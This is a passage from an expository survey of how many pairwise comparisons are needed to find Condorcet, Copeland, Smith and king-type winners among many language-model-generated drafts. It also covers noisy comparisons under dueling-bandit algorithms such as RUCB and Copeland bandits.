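Long slates judged by small panels often have no Condorcet winner, so the group needs another rule. Dey studied seven such rules, including two not yet described. The Slater set contains every response that comes first in at least one of the rankings that contradict the fewest majorities. The Markov set is defined by a random walk in which the group repeatedly compares its current response with another chosen at random and keeps the winner. The set contains the responses the group holds most often in the long run.

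For the Copeland, Slater and Markov sets, one unseen arrow can change the answer. Suppose an odd number m of responses are arranged in a circle, and each beats the (m − 1)/2 that follow it clockwise. (Evenly spaced responses on the circle of the previous section produce this tournament.) Every response has the same number of wins, so all are Copeland winners, and by symmetry all belong to the Slater and Markov sets too. A group that has seen every arrow except the one between u and v can't yet tell whether u belongs to these sets. If u wins, the pattern is complete and every response is in all three sets. If v wins, u wins fewer than half of its comparisons, which excludes it from all three. The same is true whichever arrow comes last. With five responses, for instance, a group that has seen nine of the ten arrows still doesn't know whether there are five Copeland winners or one.

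The exact number of comparisons needed is therefore m(m − 1)/2 for odd m. Dey's original theorem omitted the restriction to odd m, but a revision with Arnab Maiti adds it. For even m, the revision proves that at least (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 comparisons are needed, by adding a response that loses to all the others. For odd m, a method that is always right still needs m(m − 1)/2 comparisons on average, even if it randomises their order.

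A group that wants only one text saves very little by stopping at the first Copeland winner it can confirm instead of listing them all. *Searching for Maximum Out-Degree* (2018) shows that finding even one takes m(m − 1)/2 votes, less an amount that grows no faster than m.

Finding the Smith set of a slate of m responses can require at least m²/4 comparisons. Suppose the slate splits into two equal groups, A and B, each with a majority cycle through all its members. If every member of A beats every member of B, the Smith set is A. If just one of these results is reversed, the two cycles join and the Smith set is the entire slate. Telling these cases apart requires checking every pair between A and B.

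For the uncovered set, Dey uses a response x that loses to everything in A and beats everything in B. A member of A covers x if it beats all of B, so x is uncovered only if every member of A loses to some member of B. In the worst case, the group finds each of these losses only in its last comparison between that member and B, so it has to make every comparison between A and B. The Banks set requires the same number of comparisons, by a similar argument in which B forms a chain below x. For the bipartisan set, the argument depends on whether A wins at least half of its comparisons with B, so it shows only that the group must make about half of them.

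| Task | Votes needed in the worst case | With 1,024 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Find or rule out a Condorcet winner | 2m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ − 2 | 2,036 |
| Copeland, Slater or Markov set | all m(m − 1)/2 if m is odd | 522,753 to 523,776 |
| Smith set | at least m²/4 if m is even | 262,144 to 523,776 |
| Uncovered or Banks set | at least about m²/4 | 261,632 to 523,776 |
| Bipartisan set | at least about m²/8 | about 131,000 to 523,776 |

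At one minute per vote, 2,036 votes take 34 hours and 523,776 take almost a year without a break.

These bounds assume that the group learns only majorities. If each member instead has a consistent ranking and answers questions individually, one member can sort 1,024 drafts by merge sort with at most 9,217 comparisons, and the members' sorted lists together determine all 523,776 majorities. Each member makes about 57 times fewer comparisons than if they voted on every pair. Dey treats questions to individual voters as a separate model, which may be more useful for a small association. But few people have a perfectly consistent ranking of a thousand similar paragraphs, and the saving disappears if different people judge each pair.

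### When only a few responses are in contention

The examples that require many comparisons all have large majority cycles. If the Smith set has at most k members, the group can find it with far fewer comparisons, because a member can lose only to other members and so loses at most k − 1 comparisons.

Dey's method uses this fact to discard responses. It starts with any 2k responses and compares every pair. Each loses k − 1/2 comparisons on average, so at least one loses k or more and cannot be in the Smith set. The method discards that response, compares a new one with the 2k − 1 that remain, and repeats. When the slate runs out, the remaining responses include the whole Smith set, and every pair of them has already been compared. The Copeland, Slater, Markov, uncovered, Banks and bipartisan sets then need no further votes, because every member of the Smith set beats everything outside it,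 so these sets depend only on the majorities within it.

Dey's original paper gives the cost as order mk + m log m / log(1 − 1/k). This formula has a sign error, since log(1 − 1/k) is negative. The revision corrects the second term to m log(m/k) / log(k/(k − 1)), which makes the total roughly mk log(m/k) when k is large. Dey runs the method on many groups in parallel and charges each round for the full slate, although the slate is shrinking. Counting the votes for a single group, as described above, gives

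(2k − 1)(m − k),

so the extra logarithm is unnecessary. With 1,024 responses and a Smith set of at most ten, this is 19,266 votes. With k = 1, it is m − 1, the cost of a knockout bracket when the group already knows that a winner exists.

The group doesn't have to know k in advance. It can try k = 1, then 2, 4 and so on, each time checking whether the proposed set beats everything outside it. If k is too small, the check finds a member of the set that loses to something outside it. If the check succeeds, the set is the Smith set. The total number of comparisons is still of order m times the size of the Smith set.

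How much this shortcut helps depends on the preferences. It avoids many comparisons if one draft beats every other draft, or if a few drafts beat all the rest. It doesn't help when the Smith set contains every draft, which is usually the case when a small panel ranks many drafts at random. The same problem can arise when preferences vary along several dimensions, because McKelvey showed that majority cycles can then run through the whole space of options.

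### Settling for one king

A group that will accept any uncovered response, meaning one that reaches every other response in at most two steps along the arrows, needs far fewer than order m² comparisons. Landau studied the idea in 1953 to describe pecking orders among chickens, and Maurer later called these responses "kings".

Shen, Sheng and Wu (2003), in *Searching for Sorted Sequences of Kings in Tournaments*, find a king by repeated elimination. Their method compares any response u with all the others. If nothing beats u, then u is a king. Otherwise, the method discards u and everything u beats, then finds a king v among the rest, all of which beat u. Since v beats u and u beats the other discarded responses, v reaches every discarded response in at most two steps. It also reaches the remaining responses in at most two steps because it is a king among them, so v is a king of the whole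 slate.

A pivot that beats almost no other responses wastes a round of votes. To avoid this, Shen and colleagues first compare every pair in a group of about √(2m) of the slate's m responses, and use the one with the most wins as the pivot. With 1,024 responses, the group has 46 members and 1,035 pairs, and its best member beats at least 23 of the others. Comparing this pivot with the rest of the slate takes 978 more votes. Repeating the procedure takes at most (4√2/3)m^(3/2) votes in total, or about 61,800. They also prove that any method without randomness needs at least about 8,200 votes.

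Choosing the pivots at random takes far fewer votes. In any group, the average response beats half of the others, because every vote has one winner and one loser. A group of r responses therefore needs r − 1 votes for its pivot and leaves an average of (r − 1)/2 responses to search. If each smaller group needs at most twice its size in votes on average, this one needs at most (r − 1) + (r − 1) = 2(r − 1), which is less than twice its size. The expected total for 1,024 responses is at most 2,046 votes. The method always finds a king, though the number of votes it takes is random. *Randomized and Quantum Query Complexities of Finding a King in a Tournament* (Mande, Paraashar and Saurabh, 2023) studies how many votes randomised and quantum methods need. It is now known that order m is the best possible for randomised methods.

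The lower bound for methods without randomness again uses an opponent, who now always gives the win to the response with fewer wins so far. Suppose that the eventual king beats d responses. The first can have no wins when it loses to the king, but the second must have at least one, the third at least two, and so on, which requires about d²/2 votes. Together, those d responses must beat the rest of the slate, which by the same reasoning adds about m²/(2d) votes. The sum is smallest when d is of order m^(2/3), so the number of votes needed is at least of order m^(4/3). Nobody has closed the gap between m^(4/3) and m^(3/2) in more than twenty years.

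A slightly weaker goal is to find a response that reaches all but a share ε of the slate in at most two steps. In *A King for Almost Everyone*, Ismaili Alaoui, Lachish and Mande (2026) show that for a slate of m responses and any fixed ε, this takes on the order of m^(4/3) comparisons, and that no deterministic method can improve on that order. They also describe an earlier method by Biswas, Jayapaul and colleagues for reaching half the slate. With 1,000 responses, it forms 100 blocks of ten, each with a representative that beats the other nine, and then compares every pair of representatives. The representative with the most wins beats at least half of the others, so it reaches every response in their blocks in at most two steps.

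The new method compares pairs in two batches. The group first votes on a fixed, sparse selection of about m^(4/3) pairs. The results determine a set of order m^(2/3) responses, and the second batch compares every pair within it. Two rounds of voting would be convenient for a real group, but the proof relies on a version of Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a result from graph theory with notoriously large constants, so the bound is little guide to how many votes a slate of a thousand responses would need. Random pivots already give a full king with about two votes per response. The majorities between drafts do not change in response to which pairs are compared, so the gap in the theory matters little to a group choosing a text.

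A bigger concern is that being a king guarantees little. Suppose x beats only b, and b beats everything except x. Then x is a king because it reaches every other response through b, even though it loses to 1,022 of its 1,023 rivals. When the arrows are random, every response is usually a king (Abboud, Grossman and colleagues, 2024, *From Donkeys to Kings in Tournaments*), although a small panel of consistent voters leaves fewer kings.

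Finding a strong king, which is a slightly stricter requirement than finding a king, again takes order m² votes, even with randomness. A king is strong if, for every response u that beats it, there are more two-step paths from the king to u than from u to the king. Equivalently, no response that beats the king has more wins than it does. Ismaili Alaoui and Mande (2025) prove this lower bound in *Hardness of Finding Kings and Strong Kings*. They also show that order m² votes are necessary to decide whether a king exists in a general directed graph, where some pairs may have no arrow. Such pairs can occur in an association with an even number of members, because a tied vote leaves a pair without an arrow.

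If someone else proposes a response as a king, a group needs on the order of m² votes to check it in the worst case. This follows from the same construction used to show that finding the uncovered set takes many votes. The pivot method needs fewer votes because it chooses which response to certify and collects the necessary evidence along the way.

### Quantum queries

A quantum computer can query many pairs in superposition, and in *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (October 2026), Arora and Kumar worked out how much this would save. Up to logarithmic factors, finding a Condorcet winner takes order √m queries, the Smith set order m, a single Copeland winner order m^(3/2), and the complete Copeland set order m². The uncovered set takes between order m^(3/2) and order m². Quantum search is good at finding one decisive arrow among many, which is the difficulty in the Smith set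 example, but it helps less when the task is to count wins exactly. People cannot vote on a superposition of drafts, so an actual group cannot use these savings. The bounds do show that the problems that all need order m² comparisons classically differ considerably in difficulty.

### When the slate keeps growing

With a budget of 100 votes, a group can determine whether any slate of up to 53 responses has a Condorcet winner, but it can be sure of finding the Copeland set only on slates of up to 14. A language model can generate more responses than either limit in minutes.

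Knowing something about the preferences can make long slates manageable. Suppose every resident has single-peaked preferences over the bus lane's hours, as in the earlier example. The group votes between two neighbouring drafts from the middle of the range. If the majority prefers the one with more hours, the median resident's favourite is that draft or one with still more hours, so the group can discard the drafts with fewer. Repeating this finds the Condorcet winner among 1,024 drafts in ten votes, and 200 votes would be enough for 2^200 drafts. The result is guaranteed only if preferences are single-peaked, and the ten votes would not reveal an unusual group of residents whose preferences were not.

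Without such structure, every rule discussed here that selects only the Condorcet winner whenever one exists needs at least m − 1 votes to certify its choice. Any other response that has not lost a vote might beat everything, which would make it the only correct answer. Since each vote has one loser, B votes can certify a choice from at most B + 1 responses, so no finite budget can certify an exact winner as m grows without limit. Allowing a fixed share of exceptions does not remove the dependence on m if the group insists on certainty, because reaching 99 percent of the slate still requires 99 percent of the other responses to have lost at least once. A fixed budget can work only if the group accepts both exceptions and some chance of error, and tests its choice against random draws from D.

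## Noisy comparisons and dueling bandits

A residents' association with thousands of members can't call a full vote on every pair of drafts, but it can ask randomly chosen members to compare pairs. Each comparison is a duel, in which response y beats response z with probability P(y,z). Learning from such duels is called the dueling bandit problem, after the multi-armed bandit, a model of a gambler who finds out by trial which of several slot machines pays best. In the dueling version, the responses are the arms, and the learner picks two at a time and sees only which one won.

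*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the field and describes the standard model, which assumes that the probabilities stay fixed. The model also assumes that every answer is independent of the others, so fifty answers from one member don't count as fifty independent duels.

### What one arrow costs

Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer y to z, so that the gap is 0.1. After t duels, y's share of the wins will typically miss 60 percent by about 1/(2√t). The group can trust the result only once this error is well below the gap, so t has to be at least of order 1/gap². Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of random answers, gives a precise version. The majority's choice fails to win more than half of the duels with probability at most exp(−2t · gap²). Setting this equal to δ gives

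t = ln(1/δ) / (2 gap²).

With a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the inequality gives 150 duels, but it is cautious, and an exact calculation gives about 65. A 51–49 split needs 15,000, because a gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many duels. Lowering the chance of error from 5 percent to 0.05 percent has a much smaller effect, raising the number from 150 to 380 at a gap of 0.1.

A better method of analyzing the answers can't reduce the order of magnitude of these numbers, because a single answer barely helps distinguish a population in which 60 percent prefer y from one in which 60 percent prefer z. On average, an answer shifts the log odds between the two possibilities by only about 8 gap², or 0.08 here, and an error rate of δ requires a total shift of order log(1/δ). *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (Bhattacharyya and Dey, 2018) applies this limit to every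 voting rule that amounts to majority rule when there are two candidates.

In practice the group doesn't know the gap in advance. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) uses a test that collects answers until y's share of the n answers so far differs from 1/2 by more than √(ln(2n(n + 1)/δ)/(2n)). This margin holds for every n at once, so the group may check the result after each answer. With a gap of 0.1, the test stops after roughly 860 duels. With an exact tie, it has at least a 95 percent chance of never stopping. Language models produce many near-duplicates, which can nearly tie, so a method that has to settle every pair may take a very long time.

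Drawing a random voter for each duel also makes sense only for large groups. Among 101 voters, the closest possible majority is 51 to 50, and detecting it this way would take about 61,000 duels, while asking every voter once would take only 101.

### Regret and identification

A group that wants one text faces an identification problem. It wants to return the Condorcet winner with probability at least 1 − δ after as few duels as possible, and every duel costs the same. Much of the dueling bandit literature instead minimises regret, which charges each duel for the quality of the responses in it. If x* is the Condorcet winner, a duel between y and z costs

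½ [gap(x*,y) + gap(x*,z)].

If voters prefer x* to y by 60–40 and to z by 90–10, a duel between y and z has a regret of 0.25. Only a duel of x* against itself has zero regret.

Regret suits a service that learns while people are using it. Many early applications came from search engines, where a duel mixed the results of two ranking methods and real users had to use the mixed results. Regret also suits a chatbot that shows its users two answers. It doesn't suit the association, because only the final text matters there. The association also needs to know when it can stop, while a regret-minimising algorithm can run forever.

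The two goals can favour different duels. Comparing two poor drafts may be the quickest way to eliminate one of them, but it adds a lot of regret. Comparing the winner with itself adds no regret but provides no information.

Identification can still be used to limit regret. If the number of duels T is known in advance, a learner can identify the winner with error probability δ = 1/T and then play it against itself until the end. A wrong choice adds at most T to the regret but has probability 1/T, so it adds only a constant to the expected regret. That is why regret bounds contain log T where identification bounds contain log(1/δ). A weaker kind of regret is zero whenever at least one of the two responses in a duel is the winner. A learner can then keep its current favourite in every duel while testing challengers, and Wang and Ding prove that its total regret stays bounded however long it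 runs.

### An upper-confidence algorithm step by step

RUCB, short for relative upper confidence bound, is a good example of how these algorithms work. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*. It counts the results of every pair, and before duel t it computes an optimistic estimate for each ordered pair:

U(y,z) = y's share of wins against z + √(α ln t / N(y,z)).

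N(y,z) is the number of times y and z have been compared, and α > 1/2 controls how cautious the algorithm is. Pairs that have never been compared get an estimate above 1/2, and U(y,y) is 1/2.

The algorithm then chooses a champion from the responses whose estimates are at least 1/2 against every rival, since any of these could still be the Condorcet winner. If there are none, it chooses a response at random. The opponent is the response z with the highest U(z, champion), the one that might beat the champion by the largest margin. A voter compares the two, and the algorithm updates the counts.

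Suppose three responses have the following record after 1,000 duels, with α = 0.51.

| Pair | Duels | Result | Optimistic estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 600 | x won 62% | U(x,y) = 0.70, U(y,x) = 0.46 |
| x and z | 300 | x won 58% | U(x,z) = 0.69, U(z,x) = 0.53 |
| y and z | 100 | y won 55% | U(y,z) = 0.74, U(z,y) = 0.64 |

Response y can't be champion, because even its optimistic estimate against x is below 1/2. If x is champion, its opponent is z. If z is champion, its opponent is y, even though x has the better record against z, because y and z have been compared so few times that y's advantage could be large. If the shares stay the same, U(z,x) falls below 1/2 after about 570 comparisons of x and z. Then x is the only possible champion, and every rival's estimate against x is below the 1/2 that x has against itself, so the algorithm pairs x with itself and regret stops growing.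 The ln t term slowly raises the estimates for rarely compared pairs, so the algorithm occasionally rechecks old results.

The regret bound follows from the width of the estimated ranges. Suppose every true probability lies within its range, and a losing response y is champion against z. Then U(y,z) is at least 1/2 because y is champion, and U(z,y) is at least U(x*,y) because z is the opponent. The range for P(y,z) therefore has an upper end of at least 1/2 and a lower end of at most P(y,x*), so its width is at least gap(x*,y). Since that width is 2√(α ln t/N), y can be champion against z only while N is at most 4α ln t / gap(x*,y)². Summing over all pairs gives a regret bound of order m² log t.

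The theorem assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. Earlier algorithms also required the other responses to form a consistent order, with limits on how the gaps could vary along it. The bound for one of them, Beat the Mean, grows with the seventh power of γ, which measures departures from those limits. In the 64-response problem that Zoghi and colleagues tested, γ was 47.3, which multiplies that bound by about 530 billion.

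Their 64 responses were ranking methods for a search engine. They estimated P for each pair from 4,000 simulated user comparisons, then ran the algorithms on sets of 16, 32 and 64 for up to 4.5 million duels. RUCB had five to ten times less regret than Condorcet SAVAGE, the strongest earlier method, and reached higher accuracy in about a fifth of the time. The proof doesn't explain this success, because the experiments used α = 0.51. With that value, 16 responses and δ = 0.05, the theorem includes a start-up period of about 10^271 duels, compared with about 15,000 for α = 1.

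### When there may be no Condorcet winner

Random subsets of those 64 ranking methods had a Condorcet winner more than 97 percent of the time. But *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) describes realistic search problems in which the chance of a Condorcet winner falls quickly as the number of methods grows. On a problem with five methods and no such winner, RUCB's regret grew in proportion to the number of duels, so it never settled on a good choice.

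The Borda winner always exists. A duel between a response and a randomly drawn opponent gives a noisy estimate of the response's Borda score, so any ordinary bandit algorithm can find the winner.

Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues offer two methods for finding Copeland winners. Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB) resembles RUCB but ranks responses by how many rivals they might beat. If a Copeland winner has L defeats, showing that another response has at least L + 1 is enough to rule that response out. CCB therefore keeps a shortlist of L + 1 strong opponents for each losing response and stops testing it against everything else. Scalable Copeland Bandits (SCB) pits a response against a random opponent, repeats the duel until it is clear which one is preferred, and records a win or a loss. The average of these records estimates the response's Copeland score, which again turns the task into an ordinary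 bandit problem.

Both bounds assume that there are no ties and that the Copeland winners are few and have few defeats. With fixed gaps, CCB's regret is of order m² + m log T and SCB's of order m log m log T. Ignoring constants, with 100 responses the m² term is larger than m log T until about 10^43 duels. In a simulation with 500 responses, SCB did much better than CCB, but CCB was best on the five-method problem.

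The assumption about defeats makes these bounds consistent with the result that finding a Copeland winner can require nearly all m(m − 1)/2 reliable comparisons. At most 2d + 1 responses can have d or fewer defeats, because a group of s responses has s(s − 1)/2 defeats among its own members, or (s − 1)/2 each on average. A best response with few defeats therefore has few close competitors. In the circular tournament that requires nearly every comparison, each response has (m − 1)/2 defeats, and SCB's bound rises to order m² log T.

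In *Dueling Bandits*, Ramamohan, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016) extend the approach to the Smith, uncovered and Banks sets. Their general algorithm, UCB-TS, uses the same optimistic estimates as RUCB and adds a selection procedure for each rule. For the uncovered set, for example, the procedure looks for a response that might still reach every rival in two steps, then tests it against the opponent most likely to disprove this.

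The proof requires two properties of a selection procedure whenever the true probabilities lie below the estimates. If it matches a response with itself, that response must be in the winning set. If it matches two different responses, either both are in the set or the estimates for that pair are still loose. The regret is then at most a start-up constant plus

4α ln T · Σ r(y,z)/gap(y,z)²,

where r(y,z) is the regret of a duel between y and z, and the sum covers every pair that is not entirely inside the winning set. In the worst case this is of order m² log T. Unlike RUCB's bound, it includes the gaps between losing responses, so two bad drafts that nearly tie can make it very large. It can also be trivially small. When the Smith set contains the whole slate, as it usually does for a small panel with random rankings, every choice has zero regret and the algorithm has nothing to learn.

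| Target | Algorithm | Regret after T duels, with fixed gaps | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | RUCB | m² log T | a winner exists |
| Condorcet winner | Double Thompson sampling | m log T + m² log log T | a winner exists |
| Copeland winner | CCB | m² + m log T | no ties, few winners with few defeats |
| Copeland winner | SCB | m log m log T | no ties, few defeats |
| Smith, uncovered or Banks set | UCB-TS | m² log T | no ties |

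The second row comes from *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016), which replaces the optimistic estimates with random draws from the range of plausible values. Its bound for Copeland winners in general is m² log T.

The von Neumann winner, or maximal lottery, needs a different measure of regret, and a natural choice is the average gap by which the best single response would have beaten the responses played so far. If this average is at most ε, drawing at random from the record of played responses gives an approximate maximal lottery, meaning that no response beats it by an average gap of more than ε. Ramamohan and colleagues report that Dudík and colleagues achieved total regret of order T^(1/2) and T^(2/3) in a harder setting where preferences can depend on context. The average regret then falls like T^(−1/2) or T^(−1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes 100 or 1,000 times as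 many duels.

One direct method is to estimate P for every pair. With 100 responses, about 2,440 duels for each of the 4,950 pairs, or 12 million in total, would put every estimate within 0.05 of the true value, with 95 percent confidence in all of them together. The maximal lottery computed from these estimates then loses to no response by more than 55–45 on average. Letting two bandit algorithms play against each other, the idea behind self-play training, reduces the number of duels from order m² log m/ε² to order m log m/ε². Neither number depends on the gaps, so near-ties don't require more duels. The lottery's probabilities may still be far from the true ones, because small changes in the margins can change them a lot.

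### Identifying the winner with few duels

Now suppose a Condorcet winner exists and the group only wants to find it. Before 2026, the best general guarantee that held with high probability came from Maiti and colleagues (2024) and was of order

log(1/δ) · Σ 1/gap(x*,y)²,

summed over all the losing responses y. Each term is the cost of confirming one of the winner's victories. If there are 100 responses, the winner beats each of the others by a gap of 0.1, and δ = 0.05, this gives 99 × ln(20)/0.01, or about 29,700 duels. The formula omits constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

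In the same case, about 22,200 duels are enough for a knockout bracket if the group knows that the winner's gaps are at least 0.1. Only the winner's own matches have to come out right, and it plays at most one in each round. The group can therefore allow an error probability of 6δ/(π²r²) in round r, and these probabilities add up to at most δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 50 matches in the first round then need 175 duels each, and the final needs 370. Later matches are longer but there are fewer of them, so for a fixed gap and δ the total grows in proportion to m. Allowing the same error probability in every round would add a factor of order log log m.

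Wang and Ding build their tree-guided method from brackets like this. It starts with any response as champion and holds knockout tournaments on blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more of the other responses, and the winner of each block challenges the current champion. The responses may form cycles below the Condorcet winner, since matches without the winner don't affect the result. With gaps unknown in advance, the expected cost is of order

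(m/Δ²) [log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ)],

where Δ is the smallest gap between any two responses. No method can improve on order m log(1/δ)/Δ² in the worst case, even if it knows Δ. The weak point is that Δ includes pairs of losing responses, because a match between two tied losers might never end. If the group has a lower bound on the winner's own gaps, it can cut such matches short and the problem disappears.

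A near-tie with the winner is more serious. In the case with 100 responses, reducing one of the gaps from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of duels from 29,700 to about 59,300, and half of those go to separating the winner from that one rival. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) show in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* that the group can sometimes avoid these extra duels, because it doesn't have to confirm that x* beats a rival y if it can show that another response clearly beats y. Once the group has shown that every response but one loses to some other response, the remaining one must be the winner.

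To use this, the group has to find a strong opponent for each losing response and then certify the defeat. Suppose s of the m responses beat y by a gap of at least g. A randomly chosen opponent is one of them with probability s/m, so the group has to try about m/s opponents at about 1/g² duels each. Certifying one defeat takes another log(1/δ)/g². A larger s makes the search easier, but it means settling for weaker opponents, which raises the cost of each duel's lesson. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound of Saad and colleagues is the smaller of the old cost and

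Σ log(1/δ)/g_y² + Σ m/(s_y g_y²) + max m log(1/δ)/(s_y g_y²),

where each losing response y has its own best choice of s and g. The sums are the costs of certification and search. The last term appears because, for the hardest response, the search itself has to succeed with probability close to 1 − δ.

The gain depends on how the responses do against each other. All cases below have 100 responses and δ = 0.05, and the numbers again leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

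| Winner's gaps | Other defeats of each losing response | Old cost | Cost through strong opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none by more than 0.1 | 29,700 | no gain in order |
| 0.01 | one by a gap of 0.3 | 2.97 million | 117,000 |
| 0.01 | ten by a gap of 0.3 | 2.97 million | 14,600 |

In the last two rows, a bland compromise narrowly beats every other draft, while the other drafts beat one another by 80–20. In the first row, the winner is every other response's strongest opponent. Saad and colleagues prove that the old duel count has the right order in that case. Any method that is reliable without knowing the gaps needs at least about 4,000 duels on average.

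The new approach helps much less with near-duplicates, which are the most likely source of near-ties in generated text. If x′ is a close copy of the winner, voters will usually treat the two alike in comparisons with other texts. So x′ also beats nearly everything, and its only defeat may be its narrow loss to the winner, which leaves no strong opponent to find. A group that doesn't mind which copy it gets should ask for a response that doesn't lose to any other by more than a small margin, instead of using extra comparisons to find the exact winner.

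The algorithm repeatedly scores the remaining responses and drops the lowest eighth. It uses half of each response's duels to look for a strong opponent in the whole slate and measure how badly the response loses to it. It uses the other half to estimate the response's gap against its hardest remaining opponents, taken as a value between the lowest eighth and the lowest quarter of its gaps. This keeps the algorithm from dropping a winner that has one close rival but beats most of the others comfortably. When one response remains, the algorithm stops if the dropped responses were all clearly losing or if that response passes a direct check against every rival. Otherwise it doubles the number of duels and starts again.

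To prove that the duels spent searching are unavoidable, Saad and colleagues rearrange the gaps so that each losing response keeps the same defeats but the learner can't tell which opponents cause them. The proof also shows that when δ is very small, the budget that suffices with probability 1 − δ can be up to m times the average number of duels a good method uses. A group with a fixed budget should plan for the larger number.

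Their upper bound hides a sixth power of a logarithm, which would be about 9,500 even if the logarithm's argument were only 100, so the theorem alone doesn't establish a saving for slates of ordinary size. Simulations give some evidence of one. With 64 responses, the algorithm used fewer duels than the method of Maiti and colleagues at every tested margin of defeat for the losing responses. As the number of responses rose from 100 to 900, the number of duels it used grew more slowly than for either competing method. However, the preferences were artificial, with most pairs of losing responses exactly tied, and each method used a constant chosen in advance to offset its cautious theoretical settings.

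### Voters who rank the whole slate

A duel records a voter's preference between only two responses. A voter who ranks all m responses compares every pair, so the group can reuse the same voters for each comparison. If a Condorcet winner has gaps of at least 0.1 over 99 rivals, Hoeffding's inequality with an error of δ/99 per rival shows that 380 voters are enough to identify it. With a million responses, about 840 are enough, since the number grows only with log m.

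The same calculation shows that a larger panel can avoid losing the winner in a long slate. In the earlier example of one response with weight 100 and a million rivals with weight 1, three voters almost always missed the favourite, but a panel of 35 would find it with 95 percent confidence.

Bhattacharyya and Dey study such sampling for many voting rules. They assume that changing the winner would require changing at least εn of the n ballots, because otherwise a few unsampled voters could decide the result. The number of voters that must be sampled then depends on the rule but not on n.

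| Rule | Voters sufficient, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Plurality (most first choices) | log(1/δ)/ε² |
| Borda, or maximin (smallest worst defeat) | log(m/δ)/ε² |
| Copeland | log³(m/δ)/ε² |
| Single transferable vote | m²(m + log(1/δ))/ε² |

Borda and every rule that always selects a Condorcet winner require at least on the order of log m/ε² voters when δ is fixed. Copeland's rule has a higher bound because the proof requires estimating the margins more accurately, to within about ε/log m. Single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices, so the proof has to account for errors at every stage.

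The condition on ε can fail. Bhattacharyya and Dey cite Xia's result that, when voters draw their ballots independently from one distribution, the number of ballots that must change to alter the winner is usually of order n or √n. If it is √n, then ε is about 1/√n and the bound of log m/ε² exceeds the number of voters, so sampling has no advantage over counting every ballot.

Full rankings also require more work from each voter. Sorting 100 drafts can take a voter 573 comparisons, so 380 voters may make about 218,000, nearly ten times as many as the bracket of duels. Rankings are better when voters are hard to recruit but willing to read, and duels are better when many people will each answer one question. *Dueling Bandits: From Two-dueling to Multi-dueling* (2022) presents a middle course, an algorithm that compares several arms at a time and has a regret bound that improves as the comparison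 set grows.

### Infinitely many responses

Every bound for duels so far grows with m, so none of them gives a guarantee when the number of responses is unlimited. Such a guarantee needs a further assumption, under which a duel between two texts also gives information about others. Earlier work on continuous sets of arms mostly assumed convexity, which lets a learner improve its choice in small steps. Convexity means little for text, because there is usually no text halfway between two others.

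*Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that utility is smooth. Each response y is a point in a d-dimensional cube and has utility f(y), and the utilities of two responses differ by at most the distance between them. The share of voters who prefer y to z is ρ(f(y) − f(z)), where ρ is increasing, ρ(0) = 1/2, and the slope of ρ lies between two positive bounds.

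These assumptions guarantee a Condorcet winner. Because one number per response determines every majority, there can be no cycles. Because f is continuous and the cube is closed and bounded, f also reaches a maximum, which rules out the endless improvement in the example of the integers. (Several responses may share the maximum, in which case they tie.)

The algorithm, ARC-Duelli, divides the cube into smaller cubic regions and discards those that do badly. A win rate depends on the opponent, so within each round it compares samples from every region with the same reference response. It splits each surviving region into 2^d parts, and after each round it takes a new reference from the best region. Its regret is of order T^((d_z+1)/(d_z+2)) up to logarithmic factors. Here d_z, the zooming dimension, measures how quickly the number of small regions needed to cover the near-best responses grows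 as the regions shrink. When ρ is linear, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

To apply this method to text, the group would need a numerical representation in which nearby texts have nearly equal support. That is plausible for paraphrases, but adding "not" can reverse a statement's meaning while barely changing its position. The method also draws responses uniformly from a chosen region, but a language model can't easily write a text at a given point.

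The number of duels needed also grows exponentially with dimension. Halving the average regret takes 2^(d_z+2) times as many duels, which is 16 times as many when the zooming dimension d_z is 2 and 4,096 times as many when it is 10. The early rounds depend on d itself. With d = 10, a budget of a million duels and δ = 0.05, the algorithm needs about 1,076 duels for each of the 1,024 half-width cubes, or about 1.1 million in total, which already exceeds the budget.

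The shared utility is the most restrictive assumption for a divided group. A single score for each text can't represent voters who disagree in several dimensions and form majority cycles, even if their preferences are smooth. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues left continuous sets of arms to future work, and expected the lack of a Condorcet winner to be an even bigger problem there.

If a shared utility does exist, a group can do without smoothness by lowering its goal. Among 368 random draws from D, at least one is in the top 1 percent of the model's output with probability 97.5 percent. The group can then use duels to find a draw that loses to the best of them by a gap of at most 0.1. For responses with a consistent order, a bound by Falahatgar and colleagues, which Saad and colleagues cite, puts this at about 350,000 duels, up to constants, with a 2.5 percent chance of error. The chosen text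 then loses by no more than 60–40 to anything outside the top 1 percent, and the number of duels doesn't depend on how many texts the model could write.

This reasoning fails when there is no shared utility. On the circle described earlier, for example, if D is uniform, even a perfectly accurate choice from the slate loses to half of D.

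## Small sets that no other response clearly beats

On the circle, every response loses almost unanimously to some other response. But each one beats everything in the half-circle ahead of it, so if you take two opposite responses, every other response loses to or ties with at least one of them, even though there are infinitely many. The two form a dominating set, which means that for any response outside the set, the set contains one that at least half of the voters prefer. With a small dominating set, a group could replace an endless supply of drafts with a short list, because any text left off the list would lose to or tie with one on it.

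### Why exact dominating sets grow

When the slate is finite, the group can easily build a short list from majority votes. Some response beats at least half of the others. The group lists it, discards everything it beats, and repeats this with the responses that remain. Each step leaves fewer than half of the responses, so a slate of 1,024 needs a list of at most 10, and a slate of a million needs at most 19.

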